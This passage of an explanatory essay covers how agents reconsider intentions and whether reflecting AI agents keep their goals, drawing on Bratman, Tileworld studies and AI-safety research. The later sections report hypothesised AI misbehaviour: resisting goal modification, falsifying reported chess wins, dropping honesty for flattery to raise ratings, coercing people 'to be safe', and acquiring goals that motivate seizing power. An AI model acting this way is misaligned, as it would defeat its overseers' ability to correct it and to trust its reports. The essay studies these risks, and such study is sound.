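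More reflection doesn't remove the need to choose. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought about a question for a thousand years, he could still wonder whether a hundred copies would find a mistake. He also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines in patterns he can't now understand. The present Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies. He doubts there is a fact about which self is right.

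Different idealisations may still agree about a lot. Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would want to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can rule those goals out without deciding which version has the most authority. Where the versions disagree, he treats them as advisers and says he has to choose which to follow. This choice partly creates the standard, so no earlier standard can show that the choice is wrong. He admits he has no worked-out account of how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one.

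If Carlsmith is right, an agent can't expect a clear sign that its reflection is finished, so it has to decide when to stop. That decision depends partly on how firm its present convictions are. In the discussion of his essay, one reader argued that people with vague values mostly stand to gain from open-ended reflection, while people with firm values could lose something they think worth fighting for. Carlsmith found this plausible, though he could also imagine very uncertain people being cautious.

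The lawyer could try several kinds of reflection that she already trusts, such as talking to retired partners, taking a month's leave and writing out the case for each side. If they all point towards shorter hours, she has a good reason to change her goals, even though the change is a loss by the standard of her present ambition. If the results conflict, repeating the exercises may not help, and she may have to settle the matter by committing to one kind of life.

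## When should an agent reopen a goal it has already adopted?

Intention reconsideration means reopening a goal or plan to which an agent has committed itself. For example, a lawyer who has decided to cut her hours will soon meet reasons to reconsider, such as a partner retiring, a large case coming in, or a colleague asking whether she is sure. If she reopens the decision every time, she will never have a settled life to plan around, but if she never does, she may keep to a choice that no longer suits her. Most research on intention reconsideration concerns plans and subgoals.

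### Why commit at all?

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1992) gives two reasons why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding when the time comes. Deliberation takes time, which is often short when they have to act, and people need to coordinate both with each other and with themselves at different times. In his example, he plans to fly home on Sunday evening and to see an old friend that afternoon. The first plan means he has to work out how to get to the airport. The second rules out the afternoon limousine, so he only has to choose between a cab and a bus. His spouse can also plan to meet him when he arrives.

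Plans serve their purpose only if they are fairly stable. Suppose a woman has decided to see a play and learns on the way that a string quartet is performing nearby. Switching to the quartet would bring her 3 units more enjoyment, but comparing the two and rearranging her evening would take effort equivalent to losing 4 units. She should go to the play, even though she would choose the quartet if she were starting afresh. Bratman therefore distinguishes whether reconsidering would change the decision from whether the change would be worth the trouble.

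People can't stop to answer these questions every time something unexpected happens, because they would be deliberating about whether to deliberate. Bratman thinks they mostly rely on habits, and that a habit is reasonable if it serves a person's rational desires well enough in the long run. Suppose rethinking takes effort worth 1 and leads to a gain of 5 one time in ten. Someone who always rethinks loses 0.5 on average, so a habit of ignoring such surprises is better, even though it sometimes misses a gain. Stable habits also make people easier to plan with, since a friend will go further out of her way for a lunch date if she knows it won't be cancelled on a whim.

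This account faces an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against similar theories of moral rules. If someone follows a habit only because of its good results, it seems superstitious to follow it when the result will plainly be bad. Bratman answers by limiting the habits' scope. When reopening a decision would obviously be worthwhile, the agent must reopen it, unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgment.

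The philosopher Edward McClennen would have an agent follow a useful policy even when it has an obvious reason to reconsider. In a puzzle he discusses, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a mild toxin the next afternoon. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is no reason to drink. Anyone who foresees this will find it hard to form the intention and will probably miss the money. McClennen concludes that a person should adopt a policy of carrying out such plans, and then drink. Bratman thinks it would be unreasonable for a reflective person to drink, but he suspects that McClennen's approach may suit artificial agents. A designer can build in whichever policy works best in the long run, much as the designer of the mail sorter chose one procedure for every letter.

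### Resolutions against temptation

Temptation can make people want to reopen a decision even when they have learned nothing new. Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines a resolution as an intention meant to withstand contrary desires that the agent expects to have. Someone might resolve in the morning to work that evening, knowing that by then they will want to do something else. Weakness of will, on his account, is unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. A diner who switches restaurants on impulse, having made no such resolution, is only fickle. It can also be stubborn to keep a resolution, as when someone who resolved out of curiosity to go two days without water continues despite being desperately thirsty after one.

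Holton uses smoking to show why resolutions are needed. A smoker may want to give up soon and also want each cigarette she is offered. These desires don't conflict, because she can always give up after the next cigarette. But if she acts on her strongest desire each time, she may never stop. She could avoid this by believing that she will succeed if she refuses this cigarette and will never succeed if she accepts it. But it is hard to keep believing that accepting one cigarette rules out ever stopping, since many people give up only after several attempts. Holton argues that people resist by using willpower, which he considers a separate capacity and not just a stronger desire. He points out that blood pressure and pulse rise when people act against their inclinations. This is good evidence that resisting takes effort, but weaker evidence for a separate capacity, since choosing between two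 strong desires can also take effort.

Temptation can also change what a person judges to be best. If a smoker reconsiders with a cigarette in front of her, it may already have distorted her judgment. Bratman allows an exception when people have this kind of reason to distrust themselves, so she can reasonably refuse to reopen the question even if smoking now seems obviously right. On one common view, her resolution is two intentions, one not to smoke and one not to reconsider. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) objects that temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that the second intention may be no harder to abandon than the first.

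### A filter and an override

Bratman worked with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack to turn his theory into a design for artificial agents. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, describe an agent that stores beliefs, desires, a library of known methods, and the plans it has adopted. It reasons as follows:

1. One process looks for ways to fill in the agent's unfinished plans. Another looks for opportunities and threats when the surroundings change. Both propose options.
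2. A filter checks whether each option is compatible with the agent's current plans. Compatible options go forward for deliberation.
3. An override checks the same options for signs of an important problem or opportunity. If an incompatible option triggers the override, it goes forward too, and the agent reopens the intention it conflicts with.
4. The agent weighs the options that remain and adds its choice to its plans. It ignores everything else.

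Triggering the override only reopens the question, so the agent may still decide to keep its original intention.

The filtering has to take much less computation than deliberation, or it would save nothing. One way to do this is to check only whether two activities overlap in time and place. Such a filter will let through some options that conflict with the agent's plans and block some that don't. The override has to be imperfect as well, because if it always triggered exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip the deliberation and take the new option.

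Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reopens an intention and bold when it doesn't. They illustrate both with Rosie, a robot that goes to mend a computer display and brings a new picture tube:

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was that the better course? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the thinking took more than it gained |
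| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, nothing changed |
| A spare tube of another kind, which is worse | Carries on | Yes |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | Carries on | No, a quick comparison would have paid |
| A slightly better spare, slow to compare | Carries on | Yes, other work mattered more |

In the last case, Rosie installs the worse tube but would have chosen the better one after comparing them. Bratman and colleagues see no fault in this, because the comparison would have taken more effort than the better tube was worth.

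No setting of the override avoids every mistake. If designers make Rosie reconsider less often, it will waste less time but miss more opportunities. The right setting depends on what is at stake, so Rosie might reconsider when doing so could save an expensive tube and ignore small differences between spares. Bratman and colleagues also suggest that an agent could adjust its own override, lowering its sensitivity after too much fruitless deliberation and raising it after too many missed opportunities.

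### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulated world for testing such designs. An agent moves around a grid, pushing tiles into holes to score points and avoiding obstacles. Holes appear and disappear while it works, so a good plan can become a bad one before the agent finishes it. One version of the agent estimates the worth of a hole h by dividing its score by the walking it requires:

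score(h) / (distance to h + 2 × total distance from h to the tiles it needs).

Suppose a hole 4 steps away scores 12 points and needs two tiles, each 2 steps from the hole. Its estimated worth is 12 / (4 + 8) = 1. Another hole scores 20 points but is 10 steps away, and its tiles are 5 and 10 steps from it, so its estimated worth is 20 / (10 + 30) = 0.5.

The override is much simpler. It reopens the agent's choice if

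new hole's score − current hole's score > v,

where v is a number set by the experimenter. If v is 5 and the agent is filling the 12-point hole, the appearance of the 20-point hole triggers the override. The agent then calculates the worth of both and keeps to its original plan. A 15-point hole would not have triggered the override, even if it had been right beside the agent.

The first version of Tileworld gave the agent very little to deliberate about, so it was hard to measure what an agent gained by deliberating less. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version to compare agents that reconsidered their goals at fixed intervals. Cautious agents reconsidered at every step, bold ones only after completing a plan, and others at intervals in between. The bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds because they wasted less time reopening decisions, while the cautious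 agents did best in worlds that changed very quickly.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. The agent now had to refuel, could build stockpiles as well as fill holes, and earned extra points for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted long enough for the agent to move 80,000 steps. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, and the difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates.

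The advantage of commitment rose with the rate of change, peaked and then fell. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them, so ignoring them saves little. As the world speeds up, more options appear and the agent has less time to consider them, so ignoring them saves more. But each missed opportunity also matters more, because the agent can complete only a small share of the tasks it meets. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly everything.

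Pollack's committed agent never fell behind, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents did worse than cautious ones in fast-changing worlds. This may be partly because Pollack used the original filter, which has an override for important options, while Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents always followed their plans to the end. If so, commitment helps an agent as long as a few strong signals can still interrupt it.

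### Letting the agent choose when to reconsider

The designers of all these agents fixed in advance how committed each agent would be. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, wanted the agent to decide this itself as it ran. On each cycle, their agent observes the world, updates its beliefs and decides whether to reconsider. If so, it reviews its options, chooses what to pursue, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits. Either way, it then carries out the next step of its plan.

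To decide whether to reconsider, the agent uses Russell and Wefald's rule of thinking only when the estimated value of doing so is positive. It treats the next step of its plan as the action it will take by default, and compares that with deliberating. In a simplified Tileworld, where it only had to walk to a hole, the rule became very simple. The agent kept going if

distance to its hole < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes.

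Suppose the hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 10. If about one new hole has appeared since the agent last deliberated, the right side is 10 and the agent keeps going. If about two have appeared, the right side is 5 and it reconsiders. The agent doesn't see the new holes before it deliberates, so it estimates their number from how fast they usually appear. The rule therefore works rather like a timer, with the agent reconsidering sooner when holes usually appear faster.

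Schut and Wooldridge compared this adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one on a grid 20 squares wide. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps, with rates of change from 1 to 80 and planning times of 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps. Effectiveness was the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was the most effective at every rate of change. The bold agent beat the cautious one up to a rate of about 28, and the cautious one did better after that.

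When planning took 4 steps, it hurt the cautious agent most, because that agent made a new plan after every move. The bold and adaptive agents were about equally effective, but the adaptive agent made far fewer moves. It also reconsidered more readily when planning was slow. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during a long planning period, so the agent needs to replan sooner. This is surprising, because an agent should usually think less when thinking takes longer.

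The experimenters told the adaptive agent how often holes appeared, and that rate stayed the same throughout each trial. An agent in an unfamiliar world would have to learn the rate, and would make mistakes while doing so. The experiment is good evidence that an agent that knows the rate can use it to time its deliberation, but it doesn't show how well the method works when the agent doesn't know the rate.

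### Looking for cheap signals

In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani (2024) doubts that Schut and Wooldridge's agent engages in metareasoning, or reasoning about its own reasoning. The agent compares two rough measurements of its surroundings, which leave out obvious factors such as how many points the holes are worth and whether any new ones are close. This comparison could loosely be called metareasoning because it determines whether the agent deliberates, but every case of reconsideration would then qualify, so the label would explain little. Cariani concludes that the decision to reconsider need not resemble deliberation.

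He also rejects a more general version of Pollack and Ringuette's override, which would compare how desirable two options are overall. That comparison is most of deliberation, so making it first would save almost no work. But comparing scores alone is too narrow. Suppose an agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 97 and is walking to an 8-point hole 12 steps away when a 3-point hole appears 2 steps away. The new hole would get it to 100 much sooner, but an override triggered only by higher scores would ignore it.

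Cariani's solution is to look at the separate factors that make an option desirable, and only at those the agent can check at almost no cost. The agent reconsiders if a rival option beats its current one by a wide enough margin on any one of these factors. In symbols, it reconsiders when, for some factor i,

dᵢ(rival) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ,

where dᵢ scores an option on that factor and τᵢ is the margin required. In the Tileworld case, one factor could be how soon a hole would bring the agent to 100 points.

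The travel assistant could use the same rule. Suppose it is about to book a flight that costs $300 and takes 9 hours, and it will reconsider for a saving of more than $40 or more than 2 hours:

| New flight | Saving in money | Saving in time | Reconsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $330, 6 hours | −$30 | 3 hours | Yes |
| $250, 20 hours | $50 | −11 hours | Yes |
| $270, 7.5 hours | $30 | 1.5 hours | No |

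The second flight triggers a pointless review, since few travellers would accept 11 more hours to save $50. The third is better in both respects, yet the assistant ignores it because neither saving is large enough to trigger a review. A designer could fix this by adding a rule for options that are better on every factor, but each extra check makes the override a little more like full deliberation. Cariani hasn't yet compared his rule with others in simulations, so nobody knows how often such mistakes would matter.

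Under Cariani's rule, an agent deciding whether to deliberate also ignores anything that would take effort to find out. A parent choosing between schools can easily compare fees and distance, but how well a child would do at each school depends on many things that are hard to check. Those things count only after something else has prompted the parent to deliberate. This protects the parent from endless research, but some of the most important considerations will never prompt a second look.

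### When expectations fail

An agent can also watch for signs that its current plan is going badly. Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999), in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, simulated a factory robot, Milou, that had to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B. Its navigation system constantly rated the current plan from 0 to 1. When Milou found the main door to room A closed, the rating fell to 0. The system found another route through a cluttered corridor but rated it only 0.2, so Milou reconsidered and went to room B first.

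When Milou returned, the door was still closed and the rating fell again. Milou reconsidered, found no alternative and took the corridor. Parsons and colleagues define ideal reconsideration as deliberating exactly when this would change the agent's intentions. By that standard, the second review was a mistake, but Milou could hardly have known this without looking for alternatives. Milou also failed to notice when a newly opened door offered a shortcut, because its design only detected when its plan got worse.

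Milou could reorder its tasks but couldn't give itself a new one. Researchers on goal reasoning, including David Aha and his colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory, build agents that can. In one of their main approaches, goal-driven autonomy, the agent predicts what each step of its plan should bring about and compares this with what it observes. If the two differ, the agent looks for an explanation, forms a new goal in response, and ranks it against the old ones.

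Suppose a drone mapping a coastline expects clear water but sees an oil slick. It infers that a ship is leaking, forms the goal of finding the ship, and puts this ahead of the map. An agent that could only replan would have looked for a way to finish the map despite the oil. But the drone hasn't questioned its ultimate priorities, since its designers had already specified, in some form, that leaks matter more than maps.

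### From subgoals to final goals

In Tileworld, an agent that leaves one hole for another is still trying to score points, so an experimenter can measure whether it was right to switch. The same is roughly true when an assistant reopens its interpretation of a request, because the traveller can say whether the new interpretation is better. The traveller's corrections are also easy to get and reliable. The Tileworld results should therefore carry over fairly well to interpreting goals, although nobody has tested them as thoroughly there.

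Bratman's test for habits and Cariani's factors carry over less well to final goals, because both rely on what the agent already values, which is what it is questioning when it reviews a final goal. The reasons for stability still apply, and may be stronger, because so many other plans depend on a final goal. If the lawyer gives up her ambition, she may also have to rethink her mortgage, her promises to colleagues and where she lives.

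An agent doesn't need the right values to recognize some reasons to reconsider a goal. A man who cares about his robot puppy's happiness, for example, has a reason to reconsider once he learns that it has no feelings. An agent also has a reason to reconsider when it discovers that it can't achieve a goal, or that two of its final goals conflict. It can often notice these things without much effort.

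A change of heart is harder to deal with. If the lawyer starts to want a partnership again after a flattering dinner with the senior partners, she may have learned something about herself, or the dinner may have tempted her. She could decide in advance to review her choice once a year, at a quiet time, and to leave it alone until then unless she learns something important. Cariani considers fixed intervals too crude for agents in Tileworld, because the passing of time alone is not a reason to reconsider. For final goals, fixed intervals are partly an advantage because the timing of the review doesn't depend on the values under review or the temptation of the moment.

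## Does an agent that reasons about its goals keep them?

The lawyer may keep her ambition after her yearly review, or she may change it. Anyone who gives an artificial agent its goals will want to know whether the agent would keep them after reasoning about them. Theorems about agents with a precisely written goal suggest that they would keep it. Most reasons to expect change concern agents whose goals are vague, conflicting or unwritten, which include both people and language models.

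### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will try to protect their goals from change. An agent's goals shape everything it does afterwards, so changing them affects more of the future than almost any other action. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would destroy what it now values, so it has a strong reason to prevent the change. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives an example of a smaller change, in which a chess robot resists being made to care about checkers as well because it would then play less chess.

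In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's motive to keep its goals, and he limits it to final goals. An agent should be quick to change its subgoals when it learns of a better way to achieve its final goals.

Both list cases in which an agent might change its goals. A very poor system might let a marketer pay it to care about his products, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep part of the old ones if the alternative is destruction. An agent might also give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it and reveal that desire as a deterrent. Bostrom adds that an agent might come to value keeping its promises for its own sake so that others will trade with it. It might also drop a part of its goals that takes a lot of storage and will probably never matter.

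In these cases the agent changes its goals because the change serves the goals it already has, like the shopkeeper who becomes honest to win customers. But a series of such changes can leave an agent with goals very different from its original ones. Suppose a system avoids destruction five times, each time by giving 20% of the weight in its utility function to someone else's goals. The system had a good reason for every concession, but its original goal now has a weight of 0.8⁵, or about a third.

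### Rewriting only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that makes this kind of judgment formally. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, its surroundings and its utility function. The program can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that the rewrite has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.

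If the agent leaves its program as it is, it continues to search and may find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore has to show that making this change now is better than continuing to search. This requirement serves as a stopping rule for deliberation on every change, and it avoids the single-step shortcut that kept the teacher in her old job.

The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. It must also pass up any improvement that it can't prove is an improvement. Some such improvements will always exist, because Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

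The machine may keep its original goal but lose the ability to reason about it. Schmidhuber describes an environment where the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible. There the machine might delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher it would need to review its goal.

### Which agents refuse to change

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that a certain kind of agent will not modify its utility function, provided it changes itself only for a definite gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a stronger result and showed which kinds of agent it covers. Their agents can choose a new utility function for themselves at every step, as well as acting on the world. The agents differ in how they value the future:

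- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future by its present goal, but assumes it will go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A **realistic** agent scores the future by its present goal and foresees how a changed version of itself would act.

In one example, an agent meant to win at chess finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every outcome the top score of 1. Suppose it has ten games left and each win is worth 1. It will win 60% of the games if it keeps its goal and 10% if it stops caring about chess.

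| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may change its goal by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone. It values an action a by

Q(a) = E[u(x) + γV(x, π′)],

where x is what happens up to the next step, π′ is the policy that the agent will follow after a, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less. Both u and V use the agent's present utility function.

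According to the theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version will also act optimally by the original utility function in all the situations it actually reaches. The proof works one step at a time. If the agent turned itself into a version that would act worse in some situation that might come next, it would score lower than if it kept its present policy, so an optimal agent would not make the change. The agent may still alter itself in harmless ways, for instance to run faster.

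The result resembles the lawyer's first score, under which a change of goals could never be a gain. Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents do well by their original utility function. Their more substantial finding is that the other two kinds of agent have no such guarantee, and a designer who overlooks self-modification may well build one of them.

The theorem applies only to the utility function, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. Protecting the utility function is also unwelcome if the designer means it to improve as the agent learns, because a realistic agent will then want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. The assistant whose final goal is a low fare would resist coming to prefer easy journeys, but the one that aims to do what the traveller wants would not.

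### Goals that nobody has written down

Omohundro, Schmidhuber, and Everitt and colleagues all assume that an agent considering a change has a definite goal and judges the change by it. Omohundro didn't expect AI systems to start out that way. He thought designers might leave the goals implicit in a complicated algorithm, and that the system would then try to work out what they were, write them down as a utility function and protect that function.

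The theorems don't cover goal deliberation, in which an agent works out what its goals are. If several utility functions fit the agent's past behaviour about equally well, it can't use its utility function to choose between them, because it doesn't have one yet. It will then protect whichever one it writes down. Bostrom suggests that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are.

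### When a goal's terms lose their meaning

Even an explicit goal can become unclear when the agent learns more about the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects in its model of the world, and may not appear in it at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains.

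The agent's old utility function gives no score to states described in the new terms, so the agent has to translate its goal before it can plan. A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal through the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world and not the signal, which the agent might learn to manipulate.

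De Blanc's alternative is to match each state in the new model with states in the old one. The best match is the one that lets each model predict, as accurately as possible, what the other says will happen and what the agent will see. The worth of a new state is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t),

where φ(t | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places to stand, then discovers there are five. The third column below gives the value of each place under the translated goal. The last column gives the values when the same match is used for a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

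| Place in new model | Matching place in old model | Goal: right-hand end | Goal: second from left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of reaching the end is unchanged, because an end of the corridor still corresponds to an end. The other goal becomes a little vague, because the middle of the corridor now partly counts as the right place. The program found several different matches, and de Blanc used the best from ten runs. The method works only for small models of this kind, and de Blanc offered it as a starting point.

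People face the same problem. A conservationist may want to save a rare bird species and then learn that it interbreeds freely with a common one. She has to decide whether she was trying to save a species, some unusual birds or a set of genes. Her actions so far fit all three, and she may have had no view about which she meant. She can sincerely try to keep her goal and still end up pursuing something she would not previously have recognised as that goal.

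### Values that merge into broader ones

An agent can also change its goals while trying to make them fit together. Ngo's *Value systematization* describes agents that come to see their old values as special cases of simpler values with a wider scope. For example, a nurse may have separate rules against lying to patients and against frightening them. When she can't follow both, she may decide that both rules were ways to protect her patients' well-being, and choose whatever protects it best.

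The new principle explains her old rules but sometimes conflicts with them. Following it may mean lying in a case where she would once have told the truth without hesitating. She could satisfy the old rules by behaving well on her own ward, but a concern for well-being gives her reasons to care about what happens everywhere. Ngo considers this process the most plausible way for AI systems as capable as people to acquire broad goals that would give them a reason to seize power.

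The nurse could instead add an exception to one of the rules, or follow whichever seems more important at the time. She could also treat the principle as a summary of her rules and reject it when following it would mean telling a lie she thinks is wrong. Her values change only if she decides that the principle is what she cared about all along. She can be consistent without deciding this, so value systematization is better evidence that reflection can change an agent's goals than that it usually will.

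### Stepping back to the top

Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, argue that getting better at long tasks could itself lead an agent to examine its highest goals. They picture the agent's plan as a stack. An assistant's stack might run from serving the traveller, at the top, through planning a holiday and booking a flight, down to searching one airline's website. The argument then goes as follows:

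1. Long tasks rarely go to plan, so the agent must sometimes step back, which means dropping the lower items in the stack and thinking again from a higher one.
2. Stepping back wastes time if the agent only arrives at the same priorities again.
3. Failing to step back wastes time if fresh thought would change the priorities, because the agent is working on something it would abandon.
4. The agent should therefore step back exactly when thinking afresh about some item, with everything it now knows, would change what it is doing. Lucassen and colleagues call this the Counterfactual Priority Change criterion.
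5. As agents improve at long tasks, their behaviour should come closer to this rule, which covers every level of the stack.
6. Suppose there is a high-level goal that the agent would give up if it examined it. Giving it up would change almost everything the agent does, so the rule requires the agent to examine it.
7. The agent does so and abandons the goal.

An agent that starts to reason about its goals may have behaved well until then only because it had never examined them. On this argument, a designer can't rely on the agent to leave its goals unexamined, because the habit that would keep it from examining them also makes it worse at its work.

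The rule is like the ideal of reconsideration that the robot Milou fell short of, and it is just as hard to follow. Lucassen and colleagues accept that rebuilding the whole plan before every action would be slow, and expect agents only to approximate the rule. An agent trying to save effort would probably check the lower levels often and the top level rarely, because the lower levels go wrong more often.

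A deeper difficulty is that steps 2 and 3 depend on a standard for what counts as wasted time. Searching the wrong airline is a waste because it doesn't serve the higher goal of booking the flight. The top goal has no higher goal to judge it by. Judged by the top goal itself, abandoning it is a loss, so a realistic agent has no reason to look for grounds to abandon it.

The argument can still succeed in two ways. Training might make stepping back such a general habit that the agent does it even where it has nothing to gain. Or the goal the designers regard as the top one may not be the agent's final goal. Lucassen and colleagues have something like this in mind when they compare their agent to one that behaves well because of a mistaken belief. Suppose an assistant's final goal is to get high ratings, and it gives honest advice because it assumes honesty earns them. If it steps back and finds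 that flattery earns higher ratings, it will stop being honest. Its final goal hasn't changed, so Omohundro could be right about the agent even though the designers lose the behaviour they wanted.

### Early tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Lucassen and colleagues tested parts of this argument on OpenAI models that are now several generations old. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had to solve quadratic equations by factoring, then switch to the quadratic formula if that failed. The researchers identified when each model switched, and also interrupted it at intervals to ask whether it should try a different approach. A model that followed the rule perfectly would answer yes only at the moment it switched.

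GPT-4 answered yes noticeably more often just before it changed method, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. This fits the prediction that more capable models follow the rule more closely. However, different wordings of the question gave quite different answers, and the researchers had to choose a wording arbitrarily. They also meant to use only equations that can't be factored, but both of the sample equations they print can be, so solving those didn't require a change of method.

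A second experiment tested how well models revise their choices as they get more evidence. The models chose repeatedly among three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but none of the three GPT-4 models was consistently best, and no model reliably settled on the highest-paying lever.

The experiment closest to reflection on goals used Dominion, a card game in which players build a deck by choosing cards. The researchers drew 50 random sets of six cards and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card they preferred from each pair in a set. They then looked for cycles in these preferences, like the one that cost the woman swapping holidays $30. They showed the model each cycle and asked, in six different wordings, whether to remove it. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and chose to remove every one it was shown, whatever the wording. GPT-3.5-turbo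 kept some of its own.

GPT-4's choices show a strong preference for consistency, but not about final goals. Players want cards in order to win, so a cycle in their preferences among cards is a mistake about means, which they can correct by working out which cards best help them win. With final goals, as with the three holiday cities, consistency doesn't settle which option should come first. Even if an agent is certain to make its goals consistent, it may be impossible to predict what it will value most afterwards.

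Lucassen and colleagues suggested two interpretations of the difference between the models. More capable models might be approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them, or they might be losing the inconsistencies that had so far kept them correctable.

### Why a language model might examine its top goals

In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Herd describes a future model, SuperClaude, that developers have successfully trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. It can work on long tasks, reason well and remember some of its conclusions. When it finishes a subgoal, it decides what to do next by asking what the subgoal was for. The answer leads it back to the user's request, and usually it will stop there and deliver the results. But it may sometimes ask why it follows users' requests at all.

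Herd grants that an agent has no reason to question a goal if the only possible result is to abandon it, but he argues that an agent can have good reason to find out what its goal is. SuperClaude's top goals exist only as patterns in the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), and nobody has a precise description of them. An agent that misunderstands its goals will probably pursue them badly. Developers also want a model to think hard about its subgoals and about what users mean, and no sharp line separates this from thinking about why it serves users. One reader of the essay fairly compared assuming that a model will never think about that to assuming that an employee will never think beyond the task at hand.

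Herd doesn't claim to know what SuperClaude would conclude, and he gives a wide range of possibilities:

- Its goal really is to follow instructions, or to be helpful, harmless and honest in the way its creators meant.
- Being helpful means acting on whatever suggestions came earlier in its text, so it can supply the suggestions itself and doesn't need people.
- Harmlessness outranks everything else, so it should force people to be safe.
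- It has many small goals for different situations and should combine them into one.
- The task it happens to be doing, such as a research report, is what matters most.

A model's reasoning about its goals could go wrong even if its training went well, because the reasoning extends to situations that the training never covered. A model may have learned to be harmless in conversations about recipes and computer code, but that training doesn't determine what it will conclude when it reasons about what harmlessness would require if it ran the world. People seldom consider such extreme hypotheticals, since few of them will ever run anything large, but these questions might be relevant to a very capable system.

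Herd suggests listing every goal that would explain a model's current behaviour and asking whether the intended one is more likely than all the others combined. If the intended goal has a probability of 40% and twelve other goals have 5% each, the model probably has one of the others. But this method treats each of those other goals as a failure, even though some would lead to almost the same behaviour as the intended goal, and a model with one of them might do no harm.

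### Reflection that fixes goals in place

Herd also thinks reflection could make goals more stable. A language model currently takes on whatever goal its user suggests and drops it when the task is over. If a model came to have several lasting goals and realised that they compete for its time, it would also realise that it could fail at any of them by losing interest later. It would then have a reason to decide which goals matter most and to stop its future self from changing them. Herd compares this shift from changeable to stable goals to a liquid becoming solid.

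This is Omohundro's sequence of clarifying a goal and then protecting it, and Herd worries about that order. He once hoped that a model would fix its goals while it still understood them as its developers intended. He now thinks that unlikely unless someone arranges it, because a sensible agent will want to be sure which goals are really its own before it makes them permanent. An agent that wanted stable goals would therefore examine them first, which could change them, and would then preserve whatever goals resulted. Developers might do better to have a model work on stabilising its goals while it still follows instructions, though Herd doesn't yet know whether this would work.

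### What might keep a model's goals the same

The best reply to Herd came from a reader who distinguished reasoning about a goal from changing it. People can understand why they get thirsty and even wish they didn't, but they can't reason themselves out of thirst. Similarly, a language model can't decide to stop predicting the next piece of text. The reader accepted that following instructions is less firmly built in, but pointed out that developers have used an enormous amount of computation to train models to do it. This training may have shaped models more thoroughly than anything shapes a person's thoughts.

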